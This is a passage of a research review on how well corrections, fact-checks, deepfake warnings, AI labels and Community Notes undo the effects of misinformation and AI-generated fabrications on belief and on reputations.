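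How well a correction works depends heavily on the kind of claim. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) found a correlation of 0.48 (*d* ≈ 1.1) between correction and reduced belief when researchers had invented the false claim, but only 0.14 (*d* ≈ 0.3) when it was already circulating in the real world. The correlation was also weaker for political claims (0.15) than for health claims (0.27). An AI fabrication falls somewhere between invented and real-world claims, because the picture is new to everyone but often concerns a subject on which people already have firm views, such as immigration raids.

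A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin reached the misleading conclusion that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (*d* = 0.11 after a revision). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) traced this result to how the analysis combined two different measures. It counted the belief that corrections removed as positive and the belief that remained as negative, then averaged them.

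Suppose a false claim raises belief from 20% to 60% and a correction lowers it to 40%. The correction has removed 20 points and left 20. Counted with opposite signs, these average to zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two measures and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a remainder of 0.39. He advised against citing even these figures because the underlying experiments were so different.

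Replying to criticism, Chan and Albarracin (2025) put the correction effect at 0.39 and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect. They had pooled the measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failed corrections, while those who study lingering belief tend not to publish cases where little of it remained. If so, the published averages exaggerate both the effect of corrections and how much false belief remains after them.

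### Whether corrections backfire

Fact-checkers once worried that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. Several early studies reported this, but many of the results failed to replicate, according to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. The risk is too doubtful to justify leaving a fabrication uncorrected.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes an experiment in which readers relied less on a false claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it. They were also better at recalling the correction and the true cause. A reminder seems to help people notice that the false and corrected accounts conflict, so a newsroom can safely say what it got wrong, despite the worry that repeating a false claim makes it more believable.

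There is better evidence for a different side effect, lower belief in true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports that fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation had this effect in the United States and Poland, though they also mostly lowered belief in false claims. Neither effect was clear in Hong Kong.

### How long the benefit lasts

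In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) report simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and their colleagues got a more discouraging result with false claims about COVID-19, according to Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022). Fact-checks immediately reduced belief in the claims, but the effect had disappeared by the next survey, some weeks later. Nyhan concluded that fact-checkers would have to debunk the claims repeatedly. Repetition did not make the improvement last, however. People who read the same fact-checks in two surveys improved each time, but the first reading did not add to the effect of the second.

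The topic may explain some of the disagreement. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* reports the researchers' suggestion that the constant stream of information about COVID-19 overwhelmed the fact-checks. People have less chance to start believing a fabricated picture again if it stops circulating after a few days. A "detectable" effect may also be small, because an effect that has lost most of its size can still be detected in a large sample.

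The effect of warnings may fade too. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed people strong warnings before false political headlines and followed the participants for two weeks. The warnings helped briefly, but political bias in what people believed returned with time.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Most of this research used text. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake video still influences people who have just been told it is a deepfake. They made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before.

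In the first experiment, 175 Americans watched a minute of what looked like secret filming in a bar. John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. One group saw a deepfake, made by swapping one actor's face for another's, after a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The control group saw a real recording, without a warning, in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from –3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

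The warned group averaged 0.87, compared with –0.40 in the control group, so the fake confession clearly influenced people despite the warning. But nobody saw the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment could not measure how much the warning helped.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, included that group. It also tested a generic warning, which told people only to be aware that deepfake videos exist, and it tried both warnings on the real confession video. The average guilt ratings were:

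| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group, which could not hear the confession, gave an average guilt rating of –0.29. The deepfake raised the rating to 2.14 without a warning, an increase of 2.43 points, but only to 0.62 with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points) and left about 37%. Clark and Lewandowsky do not report these percentages, which are calculated from their ratings.

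That percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. It also depends on the measure. Clark and Lewandowsky also counted the participants who thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason. These participants made up 86.5% of the unwarned group, 47.1% of those who saw the specific warning and 10.4% of the control group. By the same arithmetic, the warning removed about 52% of the effect.

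Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 47 people who saw either warning before the deepfake and then said that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, still higher than the control group's, and 44.7% of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the first experiment, the 52 people who accepted the warning averaged 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. Disbelief in the warning therefore cannot fully explain the video's influence.

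The generic warning made people no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who saw the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings because they seem to spread doubt about all video. A false specific warning also worked on the real confession, which could add to the liar's dividend.

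In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess to eating meat. The deepfake was made with a video generator instead of face-swapping software. After the specific warning, viewers of the deepfake averaged 1.04 on whether she had been seen eating a burger, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real video without a warning. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the video to conclude that she had eaten meat. The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show how much people would have suspected her without hearing a confession. It does suggest that the result is not limited to bribery, older men or one kind of software.

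### The problem of a fictional culprit

Carter and Palmer don't exist, which makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who watches a crime film will say that the murderer is guilty, although the murder never happened. Participants may likewise have treated the confession as part of the story, even though the warning said that it was fake within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though no participant's written explanation showed this confusion.

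Participants also had no earlier opinion of Carter, no denial from him and no news report about the bribe. Voters who watch a deepfake of a well-known politician can compare it with years of other information, which might make the fake easier to dismiss, but they may also have political reasons to believe it. The experiments are good evidence that a warning doesn't reliably remove a deepfake's influence, but the 63% figure should not be applied to a real scandal.

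### Discrediting the person in the video

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of deepfake and much larger samples. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash, including a statement about dangerous roads from Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. A control group read only the briefing.

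Some viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake "and therefore the content is likely to be false". In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the woman's accent. They expected British participants to trust an Indian accent less than a British one, and thought this lower trust might make the warning more effective.

The warning lowered guilt ratings, but they stayed above the control group's. Contrary to the prediction about accents, participants judged the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings after watching it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners may have been better at hearing faults in an artificial British voice. The warning worked about equally well with both accents.

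In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Both the unflattering introduction and the warning lowered guilt ratings. But the warning did less when the witness already seemed unreliable, probably because there was less belief left to remove. Even together, the warning and the introduction removed only about half of the effect the deepfake had on participants who saw no warning and thought the witness was a doctor.

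Whether the witness was introduced as a doctor or a fraudster had a larger overall effect on the guilt ratings than the warning did. Many viewers apparently still judged her as a witness, although anyone who fully accepted that the video was fake had no reason to consider her character, because she had not said what it showed her saying.

Some of the remaining suspicion may have been reasonable. The warning said that the content was "likely" to be false, so a careful reader could still have thought the accusation might be true. The briefing also named nobody else as the driver. Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation left a gap in people's understanding of the crash, which encouraged them to keep suspecting Whittaker. They point out that corrections often remove the effect of false accusations on people's general impression of someone, although *Did he or didn’t he?*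 calls the evidence for this mixed.

### How the wording of an AI label affects belief

The warnings in these experiments filled the screen before the video began, whereas labels on social media are smaller and easier to miss. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic labels on misleading AI images that had already circulated. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its main claim.

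On average, labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, which are small effects. Wording made some difference. In the first experiment, the reduction was 0.14 for a label that said only that AI had generated the image and 0.27 for one that called it manipulated. In the second, it was 0.34 for a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people.

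This makes sense because "AI-generated" describes how someone made a picture and leaves viewers to work out whether the claim is false. The plain AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. Because every participant saw an image, the experiments show how much the labels reduced belief but not how much of the images' influence remained.

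Most people can remember a clear label for a short time. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched labelled videos of President Biden and later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos, so they mistook real videos for deepfakes more often than the reverse. But Clark and Lewandowsky's results show that a video can still influence people who remember it is fake.

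### Before or after

A newsroom that has already broadcast a fabrication can't warn its viewers in advance. Both Clark and Lewandowsky, and Spearing and colleagues, tested only warnings given beforehand and questioned participants soon after the video. Their results show that a fake can influence people who were told the truth before watching it, but not how well a correction would work the next day.

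A later correction could plausibly do worse, because viewers have had time to think about the material, discuss it and fit it into their understanding of events. Chan, Jones and colleagues found that false beliefs were harder to correct when people had come up with their own reasons to support them. A warning shown with a video also has the advantage that everyone who watches the video has a chance to see it.

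There is also evidence that correcting people after they read a headline works better than warning them beforehand. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

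Tags shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3% compared with the control group, while tags shown alongside reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand did little, with mistakes rising by 6.6% in one of the two experiments and falling by 5.7% in the other.

These percentages combine mistakes about true and false headlines. Much of the advantage of showing tags afterwards came from "true" tags, which helped people remember that true headlines were true. The results for false headlines are more relevant to correcting a fabrication. Tags shown after or alongside those headlines reduced belief a week later by similar amounts, while tags shown beforehand had no reliable effect.

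Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after a headline acts as feedback. People judge the headline, learn whether they were right, and remember the answer, especially if it surprises them. People who see "false" first may give the headline little attention and so never connect it with the tag. The result also counts against the idea that false beliefs persist mainly because people refuse to change their minds. If they did, an early tag should have worked best, because people would not yet have had a belief to change. The results fit the forgetting explanation better, perhaps because rejecting a separate headline, unlike rejecting the cause of a fire, leaves little gap to fill.

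The experiment's tags appeared seconds after the headline and reached everyone who had read it. Newsrooms take hours or weeks to issue corrections, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay makes corrections less effective. Brashier and colleagues note that people who scroll past a headline without judging it may learn less from a correction.

Other studies disagree about whether it is better to warn people before they see a false claim or correct it afterwards. Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals had a larger average effect (a correlation of 0.38) than forewarnings (0.16). In *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, a World Health Organization graphic corrected the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature, and did so equally well whether people saw it before or after the false claim. Neither timing changed the belief that a hot bath prevents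 infection. A newsroom can use both methods, by labelling a doubtful clip when it first shows it and publishing a correction if the clip turns out to be fake.

### What makes a correction work better

The best-supported advice is to replace the false account with a true one. In their review of earlier work, Hey and colleagues note that participants in experiments like the warehouse-fire one rely less on the false cause when the correction gives them another, though the false cause often still has some influence. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* concludes that corrections with an explanation work better than bare retractions, and apparently better than warnings given in advance. It recommends an explanation that accounts for as much as the false claim did and is about as complex.

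For example, telling readers only that AI had altered the sharpened picture of Alex Pretti would leave them wondering what he was holding. A better correction would add that the videos show a phone. The New York Times similarly replaced the invented quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre with his real words. In its first notice about the Margaux Blanchard article, Wired did not even tell readers what was false.

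Detailed corrections generally seem to work better, but the evidence is more mixed than the advice suggests. *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Chan, Jones and colleagues found a detailed counter-message more persuasive than a label saying "wrong". The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also recommends giving detailed reasons. Yet Chan, Jones and colleagues found that studies with more detailed corrections had both larger correction effects and more lingering belief. This is a correlation across studies, so it may mean only that researchers wrote longer corrections for claims that were harder to correct.

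The order in which a correction presents the myth and the facts matters less than whether it contains the essential information. Four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found little difference between formats that contained it. Very short corrections are weaker. In *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025), brief replies from other social media users had small effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and adding a link to a fact-check was unlikely to help much.

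Who makes the correction also matters. Hey and colleagues found that a credible corrector reduced the false claim's influence more, at least when readers knew who was speaking before they read the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim. A fact-checking site is therefore not a full substitute for the senator or broadcaster who showed the fabrication. Dick Durbin could probably have corrected more of his supporters' beliefs by describing the real video himself than by leaving a spokesperson to express regret.

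Some fabrications, such as a deepfake of an official taking a bribe at a meeting that never happened, have no true version to put in their place. A correction could simply deny the event, or it could explain who made the video, why, or how investigators found out it was fake. Such an explanation would give people a different story that still accounts for the video. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether explaining the motive or the method of detection makes a deepfake warning more effective.

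## Whether a fact-check restores the reputation of the person depicted

A false claim can keep lowering people's opinion of its target after they stop believing it. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) called this form of the continued influence effect a belief echo.

Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of Thorson's experiments, in which people read a news article about a political candidate. One group's article contained a damaging false claim followed by a correction, another's contained only the claim, and a third's contained neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who read the correction still rated the candidate lower than people who never saw the claim.

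Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways a false claim can keep hurting a candidate's reputation after it is corrected. In an affective echo, which is largely unconscious, the claim affects people's feelings about the candidate more strongly than the correction does. In a cognitive echo, people accept that the claim is false but consciously reason that a candidate who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong.

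Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how accusers choose their targets. Suppose 10% of politicians are corrupt, and 30% of the corrupt ones and 20% of the honest ones are falsely accused. About 14% of falsely accused politicians will be corrupt, so a false accusation is weak evidence against them. If forgers choose targets for their fame or party, regardless of conduct, the figure stays at 10% and the fake is no evidence about the politician's honesty. AI makes that kind of targeting easy, because a forger no longer needs a suspicious incident to build on.

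A false claim can keep hurting a person's reputation even after people accept that it is false, an effect called a "belief echo". This gives politicians a reason to spread claims about their rivals that fact-checkers will quickly disprove. Thorson found that making false claims also hurt the reputations of the politicians who made them, which is some deterrent.

### Candidates and private individuals

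*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect using mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Participants gave lower ratings to candidates who had been accused, even though the accusation was corrected, than to candidates who had never been accused. The difference appeared both immediately and up to two days later.

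Corrections did better at restoring a private individual's reputation. In the three experiments of *Did he or didn't he?*, about 900 Americans read 27 statements about a man named John. Depending on the experiment, some read that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. Some of those who read the accusation later read a retraction, which removed about 80% of the damage to John's likability in the affair and dog experiments and all of it in the tree experiment.

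Only the dog story left damage large enough to distinguish from zero, and combining the three experiments did not settle whether the damage persists. The researchers suggest that the lasting harm may be real but too small for experiments of this size to detect reliably.

Party loyalty might explain why politicians seem to fare worse than John. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that the false claim Thorson tested, about donations from a convicted felon, had a lasting effect only when the candidate belonged to the party the reader opposed. Such a claim fits what many people already think of the other side, whereas readers had no reason to expect John to misbehave. Thorson's dissertation complicates this explanation, because it found affective echoes across party lines and found that mainly cognitive echoes were linked to existing views.

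### Deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested whether fact-checks could repair the reputations of real politicians. They ran their experiments in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and published them as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) describes the work for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

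Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress, apparently sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Some participants first read general advice on spotting false news, and others read a fact-check straight after the video. The researchers questioned everyone at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

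Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinions of Pelosi and Buma. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice judged her more harshly, though they found it no more believable.

The fact-checks lowered belief in the videos even further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The general advice had almost no effect on anything. Most of the damage had faded by the last survey, about five days after the first. That is encouraging, but participants in an experiment stop seeing the fake, while one released to the public may keep circulating and its target's opponents may keep mentioning it.

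### Dan's scandal videos

In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fact-checking worked much better. Her 2,085 participants saw fake videos falsely implicating a politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes and feelings towards him and made them less willing to vote for him. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced this damage, and in some cases eliminated it.

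Using several scandals makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of one video. But as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) point out in *Beyond Credibility*, the politician was fictitious, so he had no record, supporters or enemies.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, a 2025 paper in the Journal of Politics, falls between the two results. It reports that giving people information, or prompting them to think about accuracy, only sometimes reduced the effects of deepfakes, and then only somewhat.

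### Why the results might differ

A fact-check changes what people believe, so it can repair only the damage that depends on believing the fake. In an invented example, a fake lowers a politician's approval by one point among viewers who reject it and by three among those who believe it. If 90% of viewers reject it before any fact-check, the average loss is 1.2 points, and a fact-check that convinces everyone reduces the loss only to 1 point. If just 20% reject it, the average loss is 2.6 points, and the same fact-check removes 1.6. An equally convincing fact-check could therefore seem almost useless for the Pelosi video and very effective for a plausible scandal. This would explain the cases in which Dan's fact-check removed all the damage only if the scandal videos also did almost no harm among people who rejected them.

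The content of the fakes may therefore matter a great deal. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found the plausible one much more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician's standing. Damage from extreme speech seems to depend less on whether viewers believe the fake, which fits the failure of the fact-checks for Pelosi and Buma. However, extreme speech and scandal overlap. Buma's invented speech would have been a prejudice scandal if he had given it, and prejudice was one of Dan's three subjects.

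It might also be easier to clear an unfamiliar politician. Participants knew almost nothing about Dan's politician before the video, so once they rejected the scandal they had little to hold against him. Pelosi's supporters already had a warm opinion of her, which the video could damage. But unfamiliarity can't be enough by itself, because Cohen and colleagues also used fictional candidates and found that accusations still hurt them after being corrected.

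The wording of the fact-check may also be a cause. According to Petrova, the Pelosi and Buma fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Someone who learns that a claim about immigrants is wrong may still blame Buma for making it. To clear his name, a fact-check has to tell readers that he never said it. A fact-check of a scandal is more likely to clear the politician, because the accusation it refutes is about what he did. Still, the Pelosi and Buma fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real, so at least some readers must have understood that the politicians had not said those things.

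Timing is a weaker explanation, because the Pelosi and Buma fact-checks came immediately after the videos. Natural recovery is also unlikely to explain Dan's success, since time would help a politician's reputation among people who had read no fact-check too. The damage had mostly faded by the last survey, so a better fact-check would have helped mainly in the first few days. Those days could still decide an election if the fake appeared just before the vote.

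The quality of the fakes could matter because people are more likely to believe a realistic one. The Pelosi and Buma videos had small visual glitches, and voice actors imitated the politicians. Better deepfakes might do more damage, but a fact-check might also have more damage to remove. Dan found that deepfakes did similar damage to "cheapfakes" made with ordinary editing, so using AI did not in itself make a video more harmful. That comparison does not quite test quality, since a careful edit of real footage can look more natural than a poor deepfake.

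The data can separate only some of these explanations. Dan's experiment compared editing techniques directly, and the Pelosi and Buma experiments tracked the damage over time and found much the same pattern in two countries. But the politician's fame, the content of the fake and the fact-check all differed between the two studies, so comparing their results cannot show which mattered. A new experiment could attribute the same speech and the same scandal to both a real politician and an invented one, and vary whether the fact-check refuted the statement itself or the claim that the politician made it.

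Until someone runs that test, the belief-based explanation seems the most promising, because it also explains why implausible deepfakes do more damage. It suggests that when a newsroom debunks an absurd fake, the correction may do little to restore the target's reputation, even if readers fully accept it.

### Whether video does more harm than text or crude edits

Dan found that fake videos damaged the politician but false accusations in text did not. Other researchers have found less difference between the two. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues with 443 people in Ireland. The researchers asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald.

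The deepfakes created false memories more often than text did. About 6% of people who read a fake story as text said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for ordinary audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a higher-quality one made with a paid service. But the deepfakes were not consistently more damaging than text to the politicians' reputations, and the one that created the most false memories did not do the most damage. The paid deepfake reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, while an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. None of the deepfakes affected willingness to vote for McDonald.

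Studies have also not found that people generally believe video more than other formats. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that people did not consider audiovisual disinformation more believable than the same disinformation in another form. In an experiment with 982 Americans, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text, AI-generated pictures and real videos presented out of context. Only the out-of-context video was more believable than text, and only when the topic was the Russian invasion of Ukraine, not the disappearance of flight MH370.

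These findings do not contradict Dan's, because a video can be no more believable than text and still do more damage. The Irish result is harder to reconcile with hers. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that voters can easily picture a politician they know when they read about him, but have little to react to when they read an accusation against an invented one.

Weikmann and colleagues compared three kinds of deceptive video using the same false claim, that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, favoured Christian refugees. They showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts. One contained a genuine interview clip with an accurate caption. Another had the same clip with a caption saying that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The other two used that false caption with an altered clip, either a cheapfake with audio spliced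 in from other interviews or a deepfake with a voice imitator and altered lip movements. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| Version of the video | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was the least credible version, much less credible than the genuine video (*d* = 0.63), yet it was the only one that clearly lowered von der Leyen's integrity rating (*d* = 0.30). It did not do reliably more damage than the cheapfake or the false caption, so the experiment does not show that AI is worse than crude editing. The cheapfake and the deepfake both made people more likely to believe the false claim, and the cheapfake's effect was at least as large.

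Viewers could give the post a low credibility score without realizing it was fake. Weikmann and colleagues measured credibility by asking whether the post was "factually correct" and "authentic". Someone who thought von der Leyen had made the statement, but that it was untrue, could give the post a low score for correctness and reasonably think less of her. That viewer would need to learn that she never said it. A viewer who already knew that and still thought less of her would have a belief echo, which the same correction would probably do little to remove.

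## Who sees a correction and what it does to trust in the outlet

In most experiments on corrections, the researchers put the correction in front of everyone in the group they want to correct. A newsroom can't do that with its audience, so the experiments overstate what a correction achieves in ordinary life. A rough formula for its real effect is:

share of false belief repaired = share of misled people who see the correction × share of false belief it removes in them

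If a correction removes 60% of the false belief among people who see it, but only 10% of the misled people see it, it removes 6% of the false belief overall. Making the correction perfectly persuasive would raise that to 10%, while showing the original version to twice as many people would raise it to 12%.

The formula assumes that the people who see a correction are as misled as everyone else. If they went looking for it because they already had doubts, 6% is too high. The formula also leaves out people who hear about the correction from someone who read it.

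### How many misled people read the fact-check

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) combined a survey with the web-browsing records of 2,525 Americans during the last weeks of the presidential campaign. It found that about 44% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy news site and 25% visited at least one of four large fact-checking sites. People who visited untrustworthy sites were more likely to read a fact-check (42%, compared with 12% of everyone else), perhaps because some people read more about politics.

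People who read a debunked article rarely read the fact-check that debunked it. Of the 111 participants who read such an article, only three (2.7%) also read the fact-check. If the fact-check removed 60% of the false belief among those three, it removed less than 2% of the false belief across all 111.

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 111 people. The records also miss corrections that people saw on television or heard about from friends. They concern independent fact-checkers, who have no special access to the people a false article has misled, whereas a broadcaster that corrects itself can at least address its regular viewers.

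Even a famous retraction may attract little notice. For *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues asked 253 Americans about a retraction from the previous year, when the New York Times had retracted the core of *Caliphate*, a hit podcast about a supposed Islamic State executioner. Six people (2.4%) could name the newspaper and pick out the subject. Most of the others had probably never heard the podcast and so had no false belief to correct, but anyone who had heard it could easily have missed the retraction too.

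People's resistance to corrections seems to be a smaller obstacle. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied belief in election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 American elections and found that even Donald Trump's supporters changed their views when researchers randomly assigned them to see fact-checks.

A correction to a popular AI fabrication has to reach a very large audience. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 items, of which 22 drew at least a million views. An AI-generated picture of a supposed protest in Turkey drew more than 11 million views on X alone. The items often spread across several platforms, so a correction on one of them would miss many of the people who saw the fake.

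### How Community Notes work, and how often they appear

Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, appear under the post they correct, so readers don't have to look for them. A volunteer writes a note and other volunteers rate it. X displays the note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. A note appeared under the sharpened picture of Alex Pretti.

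Most proposed Community Notes never appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.8 million notes and found that raters agreed on whether a note was helpful in only 11.5% of cases. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a 2025 review of the programme, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never received one that raters judged helpful.

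Political posts are a particular problem because they divide the people who must agree on a note. In *The trust consensus paradox*, the research organisation ISD found that about half of the notes on some 27,000 posts concerned soft news such as celebrities and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. The researcher Morgan Wack told a conference that the need for agreement across party lines suppresses more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes, snurb.info (2026) reported.

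X also stops displaying some notes when later ratings change the verdict. This happened to 30.2% of the 43,782 displayed notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Someone who sees a post a day after another reader may therefore not see the note that reader saw.

### Why notes arrive late

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, put the median at 18.1 hours. They also found that posts with notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about 6.25 hours, so the typical note appears when most of the sharing is over.

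Someone usually spots the falsehood in a post on X well before a Community Note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that 99.4% had a reply disputing the claim before anyone created the note. But these posts averaged about 1,200 direct replies each, so few readers would have seen one that disputed the claim.

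AI could help write the notes. X now lets automated accounts propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. For both kinds, when a note got a verdict, it typically took about six hours. An AI writer may notice a false post sooner than a person would, but its note must still wait for human ratings.

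When a note concerns an image or video, X can show it on other posts that contain the same material, which avoids the wait for a new note. This suits AI fabrications because the same file often comes back. The Pretti picture apparently did so after Senator Durbin's office had disowned it, but it reappeared at a House hearing, where notes on X are not shown.

In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tested whether notes from X could be attached to Bluesky posts making the same claims. Of 340 claims with notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and 48% of the matching posts were published after the note was ready. The researchers' software matched notes to posts correctly about 73% of the time, so roughly one note in four would have been on the wrong post. The study excluded claims that depended on pictures or video.

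### How much notes reduce sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 that had at least one proposed note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined posts without a displayed note into a comparison that had gathered views, likes and reposts at a similar pace, then estimated the note's effect from the difference after it appeared.

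In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1% and new views by 13.5%. The reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5% when counted from the time of posting. Slaughter and colleagues' averages imply that about 63% of the views came before the note. Those viewers would learn that the post was misleading only if they returned to it or heard some other way.

Notes that appeared within 12 hours were associated with a 24.9% fall in total reposts, compared with 4.3% for notes that took one to two days and almost nothing for later ones. On posts more than two days old, new views rose by 13.6% after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to a post that people had stopped reading. These comparisons between early and late notes are only correlations, since posts that attract quick notes may differ in other ways. The same caution applies to the more encouraging finding that notes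 about altered media had some of the largest effects.

Chuai and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a larger sample and a different method. In the final version of their study, notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement by only 14.9%, according to a publication notice from the University of Giessen (*BWL XI*). The effect was weaker for political posts and influential accounts, so notes probably do less to limit the spread of politicians' false posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that another analysis by the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation. The two results may both be right if that analysis included shares made before notes appeared.

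A note that halves later sharing prevents some people from seeing the fake, but does nothing for those who have already seen it. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* found 11 posts whose notes identified misleading or unlabelled AI material about the 2026 Iran war. Together, the posts had over 36 million views.

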